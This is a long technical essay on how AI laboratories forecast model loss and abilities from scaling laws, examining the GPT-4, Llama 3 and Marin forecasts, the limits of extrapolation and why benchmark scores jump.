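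Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would stabilise the output, but other parts, such as the embeddings, would then hardly learn. The team addressed this with the maximal update parametrization (μP), which adjusts each layer's initial parameters and learning rate according to width. With Adam, a common optimiser, the hidden layers' learning rate is inversely proportional to the width, while the input layer's stays the same. Every layer then changes at a similar speed whatever the width, so a laboratory can tune a small model and use the same settings for the large one.

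In a small image-recognition network, the best learning rate changed about tenfold under the standard method as the width grew from 256 to 8,192, but stayed the same under μP. The team then applied μP to a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, searching for settings on a 40-million-parameter version. The search used 7% of the compute needed to train the large model, which reached a loss of 1.98, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with OpenAI's original settings. Based on the exponent in the 2020 scaling study, lowering the loss by that much through scaling alone would take about 1.6 times the compute.

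This comparison was imperfect. The rerun mistakenly used a different form of attention, and the μP model needed higher numerical precision because its training kept diverging. Some settings also transfer badly. The best settings for preventing overfitting depend on the amount of data as well as model size, and the best spread of the initial parameters shifted with the number of layers.

The team also found, more directly relevant to forecasting, that wider models trained under μP nearly always did at least as well as narrower ones throughout training. They tested four-layer models with widths from 256 to 32,768, but had the resources for only one run at each width. Under the standard method, a wider model can end up with a higher loss than a narrower one at the same learning rate, which would ruin a scaling curve. Yang and colleagues had no theory of why the best settings stop changing at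 a fairly small width while the loss keeps falling, though this is what a forecaster needs.

OpenAI has not said whether it used μP for GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of μP Learning Rate Transfer* (2024) lists Pachocki among the μP paper's authors, so people at OpenAI knew the method. That is not evidence that they used it, and a laboratory can also measure the best settings at several sizes and extrapolate them.

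### The coding forecast

A loss on private code means little to a customer, so OpenAI also tried to predict scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. A program passes an exercise if it gives the right outputs, and the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts that pass. OpenAI found that, for a group of problems,

−mean of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

where α and k are positive constants. The left side is zero when a model always succeeds and large when it rarely does. The next table uses invented numbers in which each tenfold increase in compute halves it.

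| Compute (first model = 1) | −mean of log(pass rate) | Typical pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 10 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 0.29 | 75% |

The middle column follows a plain power law, while the pass rate rises quickly and then levels off. Working with the logarithm lets a forecaster extend a straight line instead of guessing the shape of the pass-rate curve.

The small models behind these predictions used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, ten times the limit for the loss forecast. OpenAI registered its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The published chart shows only the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except in the easiest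 group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

That miss may be less serious than it sounds, because when a model passes nearly every time, a few extra failures change the logarithm by a large proportion. A pass rate of 97% instead of 99% triples the left side of the formula, though few users would notice the difference.

The 15 excluded problems matter more. OpenAI could use a problem only if every model in the fit had solved it at least once, because a few thousand attempts are too few to measure a pass rate of one in a million. The method therefore covers only tasks that small models can already do occasionally. A company deciding whether to pay for a much larger model would like to know about tasks that small models cannot do at all, but the formula has no pass rates to fit for those.

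OpenAI itself gave an example where extrapolation would have failed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a competition to find tasks on which larger models do worse, and one winner was Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model must judge from the odds whether a bet was worth taking, but it is also told how the bet turned out. Among OpenAI's earlier models, the larger ones were more easily misled by the outcome, so a curve through their scores would have pointed down, but GPT-4 got nearly all the answers right.

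### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI withheld the model's size, the training compute and the make-up of the data, citing competition and safety. Fortune (2023) quotes Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, who complained that OpenAI was "disclosing *nothing* about the contents of their training set". Outsiders therefore have to take OpenAI's word that the training set did not include the codebase. They also don't know how many small models were used in the fit, whether the team left any out, or what values the fit gave for a, b and c.

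The report describes the accuracy of the loss forecast as high but gives no margin of error, and the chart's scale is too coarse to read one from. The vertical axis covers about five bits, so the estimated gap between Gopher and Chinchilla, 0.026 nats or about 0.04 bits, would take up less than 1% of its height. On the invented curve above, wasting half the large run's compute would raise the loss 0.04 bits above the prediction, so a forecast can look perfect on this chart and still miss by an amount that matters to whoever pays for the run.

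OpenAI may also have made forecasts that it didn't publish. The report claims success in predicting "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance, but readers can't tell how many others the team tried to predict. No one outside the company saw the forecasts before the results were in. According to the *Retrospective*, training ended in August 2022, seven months before OpenAI published anything about the forecasts.

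The essayist had made a separate forecast a month before GPT-4's release, using only public information. It put GPT-4's compute at about a quarter of Epoch AI's later estimate. It also predicted a score of 79.4% on MMLU, which implies about 50% more wrong answers than GPT-4 gave in scoring 86.4%. The forecast of the loss is harder to judge. The essay estimates GPT-4's loss from OpenAI's chart at about 1.2 bits per word and converts this to 1.73 nats, but 1.2 bits is 0.83 nats. The chart also shows loss on OpenAI's code, which can't confirm a forecast for general text.

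OpenAI has since released some of the numbers in a 2026 post by Pachocki, which gives GPT-4 a loss of about 0.91 nats and GPT-3.5 about 0.99, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These figures come from the company's current evaluation set. Both the set and the unit may differ from those used in 2023, which could explain why 0.91 doesn't match the 0.83 on the old chart. Without the original prediction, we can't tell from the new figure how accurate the forecast was. Comparisons with competitors don't help either, because each company measures loss on its own code. Anthropic considers only the slopes comparable, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reports.

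### Forecasts from other laboratories

Other developers have disclosed more. Meta described its planning in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Marin, an open research project, published the Delphi family of models together with the curve that predicted the largest model's loss. FriendliAI's *About Delphi* summarises the result. The computer scientist Percy Liang announced Marin's later forecast for a second large run in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026).

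| Forecast | Compute of the large run (FLOP) | Extrapolation in compute | Published outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, loss | 2.2 × 10^25 (outside estimate) | at least 10,000-fold | "high accuracy", no figure |
| Llama 3, benchmark score | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3,800-fold | forecast slightly too low |
| Delphi, loss | 1 × 10^23 | 300-fold | within 0.2% |
| Marin's second run, loss | 1 × 10^23 | not given | lower than the 2.252 forecast |

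Llama 3 is the clearest public case of using a scaling curve to choose the size of a very expensive model. Meta trained models with 40 million to 16 billion parameters, using between 6 × 10^18 and 10^22 FLOP. At each compute budget, it took the bottom of the U-shaped loss curve as the best size, as DeepMind had done. It then fitted a power law to the best number of training tokens and extended it to the budget of the large run, which gave 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens because it had noticed that the U becomes flatter at larger budgets, so small departures from the predicted optimum have little effect on the loss.

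Over so long an extrapolation, the recommended number of tokens is also very sensitive to the fitted exponent. Meta's published fit gives the best number of tokens as 0.29 × C^0.53. With C at 3.8 × 10^25, this comes to about 10.5 trillion tokens, which would imply a model of about 600 billion parameters. An exponent of 0.538 instead gives Meta's figure of 16.55 trillion tokens, which is over 50% more.

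Meta also forecast the model's score on ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, in two steps. It first used only the small runs to relate compute to the probability that a model gives the correct answer. It then related that probability to the score, adding the Llama 2 models, the largest of which had used about a fiftieth of the new model's compute. The forecast therefore extrapolated less far than the 3,800-fold gap in compute suggests. The Llama 2 models also had a different data mix and tokenizer. Still, Meta could make such a forecast before training began, and it helps predict usefulness as well as loss.

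Marin's forecasts are for smaller models but are better documented. The largest Delphi model had 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, using about a third of GPT-3's compute. Marin registered its prediction beforehand, so it could not hide a failure. At a loss of 2.5 nats, an error of 0.2% would be 0.005 nats, which is less than the random variation between runs in the 2020 study.

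For its second run, Marin published the forecast before launch, which OpenAI had not done for GPT-4. The model was a mixture-of-experts, which used only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for each token. Its final loss was lower than the predicted 2.252. A lower loss is good for Marin, but it is still a forecast error, and only the size of the error would show how much to trust the next forecast. Neither run provides much evidence about extrapolation to the frontier, since GPT-4 used about 220 times as much compute as either, by Epoch AI's estimate.

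### What OpenAI's staff said about GPT-4.5

OpenAI's next model on this scale was GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told Alex Kantrowitz in *OpenAI Chief Research Officer Mark Chen* (2025) that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all its earlier ones, and that GPT-4.5 performed as projected. He denied that returns had started to diminish. He gave no figures, so his account is weaker public evidence than the GPT-4 chart.

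Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* quotes a team member on the podcast recalling that when work began they "knew that we had a big new cluster coming online". As with GPT-4, OpenAI committed to the computers before the run. The team started planning a year before training and first made several very large "de-risking runs". One team member was still surprised by how differently various parts of the work scaled.

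Staff also changed the run during training. Chen said that OpenAI often stops, diagnoses and restarts its large runs, and that it did so with GPT-4. One participant in the podcast said that some changes made during the GPT-4.5 run helped more than expected. If engineers investigate whenever the loss drifts above the predicted line, and keep fixing things until it comes back, the line is partly a target, which complicates treating the forecast as a test. This helps the laboratory catch expensive bugs. But a final loss close to the line then shows that a skilled team could reach the predicted value with repairs, and a less skilled team might spend the same money and miss it.

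According to figures OpenAI published in 2026, the loss fell from about 0.91 for GPT-4 to 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a drop of just under 4%. The team had aimed for a tenfold increase in scale. The 2020 study's exponent would give an 11% reduction for ten times the compute, but that law doesn't include a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and on text as predictable as code, the floor may account for much of the remaining loss. A change of tokenizer between the models may also have hidden some of the gain. The drop of 0.034 nats could therefore be exactly what Chen's colleagues had projected, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this without seeing the projection.

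## How far a fitted curve can be trusted beyond its data

The GPT-4 forecast and a few others show that a curve fitted to small training runs can be accurate for much larger ones, but not how often such curves fail or by how much. A planner has to fit a line to a few noisy points and extrapolate far beyond them, which is an old problem in statistics.

### Two curves that agree where the data are

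Suppose a laboratory has trained small models with between 1 and 1,000 units of compute and wants to forecast the loss at 10 million units. That is a 10,000-fold extrapolation, about as long as the one for GPT-4. Two formulas fit its results:

without a floor: loss = 3 × C^−0.05

with a floor of 1: loss = 1 + 2 × C^−0.0834

| Compute (C) | Loss without a floor | Loss with a floor of 1 |
|---|---|---|
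| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 2.67 | 2.65 |
| 100 | 2.38 | 2.36 |
| 1,000 | 2.12 | 2.12 |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.34 | 1.52 |

Up to 1,000 units, the curves differ by at most about 1%, or 0.025 nats. That is close to the random variation between runs in the 2020 study, about 0.02 nats, so a laboratory with one run at each size could not tell which formula was right. At 10 million units, the curves are 0.18 nats apart.

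The error looks larger when measured in compute. If the floor is real and the laboratory leaves it out of its formula, the large run ends at a loss of 1.52 instead of the predicted 1.34. Under that formula, a loss of 1.52 requires only about 790,000 units of compute, a thirteenth of what the laboratory used. With the floor included, reaching 1.34 would take about 1.7 billion units, or 170 times the budget.

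An intermediate run of 100,000 units can show which curve predicts better, at 1% of the cost of the large run. At that size the curves differ by 0.08 nats, about four times the random variation.

### How small errors grow

Even when the formula is right, small errors in the measured losses can also make a forecast wrong. Suppose the loss follows a pure power law, and a straight line is fitted on logarithmic axes to four runs, at 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units. If the loss of the largest run is 1% too high, the forecast for 10 million units rises by 1.9%. The same error in the smallest run makes the line steeper and lowers the forecast by 1.4%. With an independent random error of 1% in every run, the forecast has a standard error of about 2.5%. Adding a fifth run at 100,000 units cuts this to 1.3%.

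Because the exponents are so small, a 2.5% error in the loss corresponds to a lot of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss by 2.5% takes about 65% more compute.

The smallest models are also the hardest to tune, so their losses are the most likely to be too high. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models of 4 million to 268 million parameters, trained with randomly chosen settings. For the smallest models, only 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% for models of 134 million parameters. A curve fitted to the best of 4 settings at each size showed no scaling law. With 64 settings the law was clear but its forecasts were poor, and they became accurate only with 256. A laboratory that tunes its smallest models too little will tend to get a line that is too steep, and so expect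 a lower loss from the large run than it will get.

However, thorough tuning did not give a reliable estimate of the floor. Lourie and colleagues compared several independent fits, each based on 128 runs with models of up to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed well near the data, but their floors differed greatly.

This affected a choice between two Transformer designs. A Transformer contains normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through it, and designers can put them before or after each block of computation. Lourie and colleagues fitted a curve to each design. When they let each curve have its own floor, the curves predicted that normalisation after the block would eventually perform better, at sizes beyond any they had tested. When they gave both curves the same floor, the curves predicted that normalisation before the block would stay ahead. They preferred normalisation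 before the block, as the field already did, because it was easier to tune and scaled better at sizes near those tested. For a very large model, a choice based on the curves alone would have depended on the assumption about the floor.

Researchers often estimate a forecast's error range by bootstrapping. They draw random samples from their runs, refit the curve to each sample and measure how much the forecasts vary. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that this range is too narrow, because it covers uncertainty about the curve but not the scatter of a new run around it. The paper describes a remedy called conformal prediction, in which researchers hold back the larger runs, forecast them from the smaller ones, and set the range from the errors. This is a better test, but it assumes that the error on the final run will resemble the errors on the held-back ones. That assumption is doubtful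 if the held-back runs are 10 times larger than the rest and the final run is 10,000 times larger.

### Error rates in published models

The broadest evidence on accuracy comes from *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025). They collected the losses of 485 published models from more than 40 families and fitted over 1,000 curves. They fitted each curve to the smaller models in a family and used it to forecast the loss of the largest.

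The best error they typically achieved was about 4%. They doubt that much better is possible, because retraining the same design from a different random start can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Marin's error of 0.2% on its Delphi model suggests this is too pessimistic for a team that designs its small runs for forecasting, which most of the families in the collection were not built for.

Choshen and colleagues consider even an error of 20% good enough for many research decisions, because the changes that researchers test often move the loss by more than that, but a budget needs a stricter standard. Their baseline, which assumed that the large model would be no better than the best small one, was off by 18% on average. A forecast with an error that large is therefore no evidence that the large run will improve on the small ones. Even a 4% error is more than a third of the 11% reduction in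 loss that the 2020 study's exponent gives for ten times the compute.

The errors also varied greatly between families. For OLMo, an open model family, the team predicted the loss of a 7-billion-parameter model to within 1% using only the training records of 1-billion-parameter models. For Meta's OPT family, forecasts for the 175-billion-parameter model were off by 37%, 25% and 15% when based on models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, respectively. These tests were demanding because each used a single model size and took the effect of size from other research. In a third family, Pythia, one anomalous model made many of the fits unreliable, and cross-checking the small models against one another did not reveal the problem.

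Because of these failures, they advise laboratories to train at least five models, since several small ones can be more useful than one larger one. They also advise fitting the curve to losses recorded throughout training, not only the final ones, but leaving out the earliest. For some model families, ignoring the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from over 15% to between 4% and 10%.

They also found that a laboratory can forecast the final loss from the first 30% or so of the large run itself. That could justify stopping a disappointing run, but only after nearly a third of the compute has been used.

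Papers on scaling laws often omit details that readers need to judge them. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers and found that only 28 described how they fitted their curves and 19 supplied the code. Most reported no meaningful check of the resulting law, and only 13 trained a model with more than 2 billion parameters. The survey found no consensus on how far beyond the data a law stays accurate.

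Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of runs to see how much the analyst's choices matter. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the fitted optimum was below 18 for budgets above 10^22 FLOP. When they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. Both subsets excluded the usual answer of 20, and nothing in the fit indicated a problem. The choice of learning rates and even the starting values for the fitting program also changed the results.

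### Checking the choice as well as the forecast

A laboratory normally trains a large model using only the option that did best in its small runs, so it never learns whether a rejected option would have been better. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DataDecide* by training models on 25 versions of a training dataset at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random starts each, for a total of 1,050 models. For every pair of datasets, they could then check whether the one that did better in small models also did better at 1 billion parameters, judged by the average score on ten multiple-choice tests.

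Ranking the datasets by the scores of models with 150 million parameters, which each take about 2% of the compute of the largest model, gave the right answer for about 80% of pairs of datasets. The team also tried eight ways of fitting curves through several model sizes, and none led to better decisions for the same compute.

This is a little surprising, because a curve, unlike a ranking at one size, can in principle predict that one dataset will overtake another. The trends often appeared to cross, but Magnusson and colleagues found it hard to separate real crossings from chance, since repeated runs of the largest models could differ by around two percentage points. Fitting a curve also adds uncertainty, which may have cancelled the benefit.

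Choosing between two options should be easier than forecasting the performance of either one, because an error that affects both equally doesn't change their ranking. Picking the better option in 80% of pairs is useful, though one choice in five is still wrong. The largest models in the study used only about a five-hundredth of GPT-3's compute, so the success rate may not hold at the scale where mistakes are expensive.

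### Curves that change slope

*Foundations of the Scaling Law* divides a typical curve into three parts, following Hestness and colleagues. With very little data, the model barely beats guessing and the loss stays on a plateau. In the middle part, the only one a single exponent describes, the loss falls as a power law. Finally, the loss flattens towards its floor.

The slope of the curve may not stay constant beyond the fitted range. Barkeshli and colleagues reanalysed the Chinchilla runs with a separate curve for each model size. The exponent for training data ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, while the standard formula uses a single value of about 0.37. The separate curves fitted much better, though partly because they have more adjustable numbers. If the exponent does change with model size, a forecast for a much larger model relies on an average that may not apply to it.

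Some researchers use formulas with a built-in break, where the slope changes. Such a formula can describe a bend in the existing data but can't predict where one will occur beyond that data. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) used such a formula to predict test scores rather than loss. Its errors were about four times as large for unfamiliar families of models as for repeat runs of familiar ones, even though they gave it the models' true losses.

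### Why power laws should hold at all

A good theory could tell a planner how far to trust the line. Several now explain why loss might follow a power law.

One starts from the idea that text contains a few common patterns and a great many rare ones. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* ranks the patterns by how common they are. The pattern at rank r appears with a frequency proportional to r^−ζ, and a model that hasn't learned it loses an amount proportional to r^−β. A model trained on D tokens has probably met the patterns down to a rank proportional to D^(1/ζ). Adding up the losses from all the rarer ones gives

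loss above the floor ∝ D^(−(β−1)/ζ)

For example, if β were 1.4 and ζ were 2, the exponent would be 0.2. Training on ten times as much text would then reach about three times as many patterns and cut the loss above the floor by 37%. If the patterns run out, the power law ends and the remaining loss above the floor shrinks much faster. Nobody has counted the patterns in human language, so a planner can't calculate where that would happen.

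Cagnetta and colleagues theorize that more training text (D) lets a model use fainter links to words further back, because the chance variation that hides those links shrinks in proportion to 1/√D. Their derivation applies only when the model's reach, meaning how far back it can use such links, is much shorter than the context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. As the reach approaches the window's length, the window starts to limit how far the loss can fall, and more text helps less. The theory therefore includes a limit to the trend, though the evidence for it comes only from small models.

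An experiment by Barkeshli and colleagues complicates explanations that attribute the power law in the loss to power laws in the text. They trained two-layer Transformers to predict random walks on a network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, built so that the data contained no power laws, and the loss still followed one. A power law fitted the loss much better than an exponential curve did, with a mean squared error about 7 times smaller as a function of model size and 24 times smaller as a function of the amount of data. The exponent did depend on the type of data. For model size, it was 0.98 on artificial text generated from the frequencies of word pairs and about 0.5 on real text.

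Encouragingly, power laws arise in such different settings that they don't seem to depend on one fragile condition. But each explanation has its own limits, and a laboratory that doesn't know which mechanism is at work can't know which limit it will reach first. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, accepts that a scaling law may summarise results without a complete account of their cause. None of these explanations predicts the amount of compute at which the curve for a frontier model will bend.

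### When the text runs out

The compute-optimal curve assumes that every increase in compute comes with more fresh training text. A shortage of text is the easiest cause of failure to foresee, because a laboratory knows how much text it has.

Suppose a laboratory has only 15.6 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used to train Llama 3. For that much data, the corrected Chinchilla formula gives a model size of about a trillion parameters and a training budget of 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the laboratory uses more compute without finding more text, it can only make the model larger.

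| Compute (first run = 1) | Loss with enough fresh text | Loss with text fixed at 15.6 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.881 | 1.881 |
| 10 | 1.859 | 1.863 |
| 100 | 1.845 | 1.855 |
| 1,000 | 1.836 | 1.851 |

These budgets are far beyond the experiments used to fit the formula, so the predicted losses are only illustrative. How the curve bends is more informative. With the amount of training text fixed, the first tenfold increase in compute brings 84% of the expected improvement, but the third brings only 38%, and the predicted loss never falls below 1.848, however large the model.

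The bend is hard to notice at first because, after the first tenfold increase, the loss is only about 0.004 nats above the expected value, well within the random variation between runs. Small runs don't show the bend because they have plenty of text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found a contradiction between their own laws that involved the same kind of limit.

A laboratory can also train on its text more than once, but a curve fitted to models that saw each token once may not apply to models that saw it several times. Li and colleagues list several studies that had to add terms to the standard formula for repeated text, in some cases to capture its diminishing value. Choshen and colleagues found that in four model families trained on repeated text, the constants of the data term were related differently than in most other families.

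A planner can test the effect of repeated text cheaply by training small models on a small amount of text, repeated as often as the large model would have to repeat its own. Text from other sources, including AI-generated text, could postpone a shortage of text, but it changes the training recipe, so the planner would need to fit a new curve.

### Observations or laws

Critics often object that scaling laws are only observations and shouldn't be called laws. Experience with power laws in other fields supports some of their caution. In *Power laws in physics* (2022), the physicist Sethna warns that power laws are easy to fit but hard to measure and interpret well, and notes that published examples may cover only one or two factors of ten. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) adds that a straight line on logarithmic axes can account for most of the variation in data that follow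 some other rule. That paper covers how often events of different sizes occur, not loss, but the two curves at the start of this section show the same danger.

The best argument for trusting the curves beyond their data is their track record. The compute trend in the 2020 study covered eight orders of magnitude, and the losses of GPT-3 and GPT-4 later fell close to the expected lines. A regularity can be useful without being exact or universal. Engineers rely on Hooke's law, that a spring stretches in proportion to the force on it, although it fails for any spring pulled hard enough.

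This record is a good reason to expect that a well-executed run with an unchanged recipe, using ten or a hundred times the compute of the largest test run, will end near a carefully fitted curve with a floor. It gives much weaker support for extrapolating further, where the main public evidence is a single case, the GPT-4 forecast.

The successful forecasts were mostly a series of shorter extrapolations, corrected along the way, rather than one long extrapolation from a curve drawn in 2020. Between runs, laboratories changed the training text, the architecture and the balance between model size and data, and they fitted new curves to the results. The record is also selective, since a company has little reason to publish a forecast that failed.

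A laboratory can keep correcting its curve in this way if it scales up tenfold at a time. But a company that orders data centres years in advance, for runs thousands of times larger than any it has done with the same recipe, has to commit much of the money before doing the intermediate runs.

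## What lower loss says about useful abilities

Even if a laboratory predicts its next model's loss to within 1% by extrapolation, it still has to work out what a model with that loss could do for customers, because they don't pay for low loss itself. The evidence for this step, called Usefulness, is much more mixed than the evidence for the loss curves.

### How a smooth average can hide a jump

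Any one ability affects only a tiny share of the tokens that the loss averages over. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that can't add might have a loss of 3 nats on these tokens, and a model that adds reliably might have a loss of 0.1. Learning to add would then lower the average by 2.9/100,000, or about 0.00003 nats. The random variation between runs in the 2020 study was about 0.02 nats, almost 700 times as much, so nobody could spot the new ability on a plot of the loss.

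Ganguli and colleagues say a model's specific abilities are harder to predict than its overall loss, much as a single day's weather is harder to predict than a seasonal average. Their clearest example is three-digit addition in the GPT-3 series. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, the model with 13 billion got 8% right, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. The largest model used about 14 times as much compute as the 13-billion-parameter model, which by the 2020 scaling-law exponent should lower the loss by only 12%. A planner who had tested only the small models would have seen accuracy stay near zero.

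They give two more examples. On the exam questions of MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, DeepMind's Gopher models with fewer than 6 billion parameters all scored under 30%, but the full model with 280 billion scored 60%. In a series of Google models that write short programs, the share of programs that solved the problem hardly changed over a hundredfold increase in model size, then rose from 6% to 13% when the size roughly doubled from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters.

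These results show that the gains were hard to predict, but they are weaker evidence that the gains were sudden. OpenAI trained no GPT-3 model between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so its results can't show whether accuracy on addition improved gradually or all at once in that range.

### Whether the jumps come from the scoring rule

Some researchers think that many of these jumps come from the choice of metric used to score the tests and from using too few test samples. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) summarises this work, which includes a 2023 paper of Schaeffer's.

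Measured accuracy depends on the metric. Suppose an answer is five tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 40% | 1% |
| 60% | 8% |
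| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 77% |

The left column rises steadily, while the right column stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. A test with too few questions makes the contrast sharper. A model in the top row would most likely score zero on a test of 1,000 questions, so it would seem to have no ability even though it already gets one token in five right.

If this causes a jump, a forecaster can extrapolate the smooth quantity and then convert the result to a score. OpenAI used a similar idea to forecast GPT-4's coding ability, extrapolating the logarithm of the pass rate.

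But changing the metric does not remove every jump. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, cite a study in which some breakthroughs remained "stubbornly emergent" under other metrics. Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team also tried the Brier score, which gives partial credit based on the probability the model gives each option, but it did not make multiple-choice results any easier to predict. They mention another study that found abilities to be predictable only once the loss had fallen below a certain threshold. A planner whose small models all have losses above that threshold would have nothing to extrapolate.

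The dispute is about whether anyone could have predicted a jump. It matters less to the customer, because an invoice with four correct digits out of five is still wrong. A company that needs correct invoices gets little from a model in the first three rows of the table and a lot from one in the last.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Schaeffer and Schoelkopf's team also found a more specific reason why scores follow compute less closely than loss does. They took five families of open models and a dozen common multiple-choice tests. For every question, they measured how strongly a model's result on it correlated with the compute used to train the model. They then followed the calculation that turns the model's probabilities into a mark:

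1. Take the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, out of everything it could have written. On the science test ARC Challenge, about 90% of questions had a correlation with compute above 0.75.
2. Turn the logarithm back into a probability. This leaves the order of the models unchanged, so rank correlations stay the same.
3. Divide by the total probability of the answers on offer, so that they add up to one. Now only 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75.
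4. Give one point if the correct answer has the highest probability and none otherwise. The correlations fell again.

A multiple-choice score is harder to predict from loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 1% and the three wrong ones 0.5%, 0.3% and 0.2%. It picks the correct answer. A larger model gives the correct answer 4%, four times as much, but what it has learned also raises one of the wrong answers to 5%. It picks that answer, and its score on the question drops from one to zero. To forecast the score, a planner would also have to forecast the probability of each wrong answer, and the training loss contains almost no information about that.

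The measures ranked in the same order of predictability at least 82% of the time across the tests, model families and ways of summarising the correlations.

A planner can draw only limited conclusions from this, for two reasons. The correlations are for single questions, and a test with thousands of questions averages out much of the noise. The mechanism is also specific to multiple-choice questions, whereas customers mostly ask models to write something. It is a good explanation of why scores on multiple-choice tests improve unevenly, but it doesn't show that the models' usefulness improves just as unevenly.

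### Forecasting scores in two steps

The usual way to forecast a score is to predict the large model's loss from its size and training data, and then convert the loss to a score with a second curve fitted to smaller models. Meta forecast Llama 3's score on ARC Challenge roughly like this. The second curve is normally a logistic function, which is S-shaped:

score = s + r / (1 + e^(k(L − m)))

Here L is the loss, s is the score from guessing, r is the most a model can gain above that, m is the loss at the middle of the S-curve, and k sets the curve's steepness. The next table uses invented values, with s = 25%, r = 70%, k = 10 and m = 1 nat.

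| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 25% |
| 1.3 | 28% |
| 1.1 | 44% |
| 1.0 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 76% |
| 0.7 | 92% |

Reducing loss by 0.2 nats adds about 3 points to the score at the top of the table and 32 points in the middle. There, an error of only 0.05 nats in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by about 9 points. The problem is worse if all the small models have losses of 1.3 or more, because their scores are then barely above guessing and many different S-curves fit them equally well.

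Hu and colleagues point out that the method assumes that the average loss contains enough information to predict the score on every task, and that the relationship between loss and score is logistic. They consider such formulas too rigid. Their own method gives a neural network the loss on each token, along with the model's earlier scores, so it can use differences that are lost in the average.

The method can still be very accurate. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Bhagia, Liu and colleagues used it to predict the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens. They compared several kinds of loss as the link between the two steps, including the loss on the test's correct answers and the loss on C4, a large collection of web text.

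| Test | Questions | Error using loss on the test's answers (points) | Error using loss on web text (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 10,042 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 0.9 |

An error of about one point on MMLU is excellent. An error of 10.4 points is larger than Chinchilla's advantage over Gopher on MMLU, so a forecast that far off could fail to distinguish a successful large run from a disappointing one. ARC Challenge is a small test, but with 1,172 questions the standard error from the choice of questions is at most about 1.5 points, which explains little of the miss. The kind of loss that gave better forecasts on two of the tests also gave much worse ones on the third, which is a problem because a planner has to choose between them before seeing the large model's score.

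The same team also tried predicting the score directly from model size and data with one formula. This gave larger errors on four of eight tasks, and for one of them the fitted formula did not depend on model size. Splitting the forecast into two steps therefore seems to help.

### How often task forecasts work

A few good forecasts don't show how often the method works. Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks, many from well-known tests, that Gadre and colleagues had used in their study of over-training. In the best case, the score forms a straight line when plotted against the exponential of the loss, but this happened for only 18 of the tasks (39%). On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to read, or showed no trend.

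That figure may be too pessimistic for frontier models. The largest model Gadre and colleagues trained had 6.9 billion parameters, and a task that is too hard for every model in a study can't show a trend. Lourie and colleagues themselves found a related case in BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, which looked trendless in one set of models with similar losses but showed a trend in another set with a wider range. A planner has the same problem, though, since only the small models are available before the large run.

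They also found that the choice of test text can change the conclusion. They compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama, another public collection. When they measured loss on C4, the two groups followed the same curve on HellaSwag. When they measured it on code, the models trained on C4 seemed far better for a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, changing the test text reversed which training collection looked better. This is another reason to be careful with OpenAI's published losses on its own code.

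Loss is a much better guide to abilities when the training data stays the same. In their 2026 overview of small-scale experiments, Lourie and colleagues describe a study in which models trained on the same data had equal abilities when they had equal loss, even if they differed in size, settings, architecture or tokenizer. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) adds that different training data can lead to different scores for the same compute. But developers rarely keep their data fixed from one generation of models to the next, and in Patel and Han's experiments better data was the largest source of progress.

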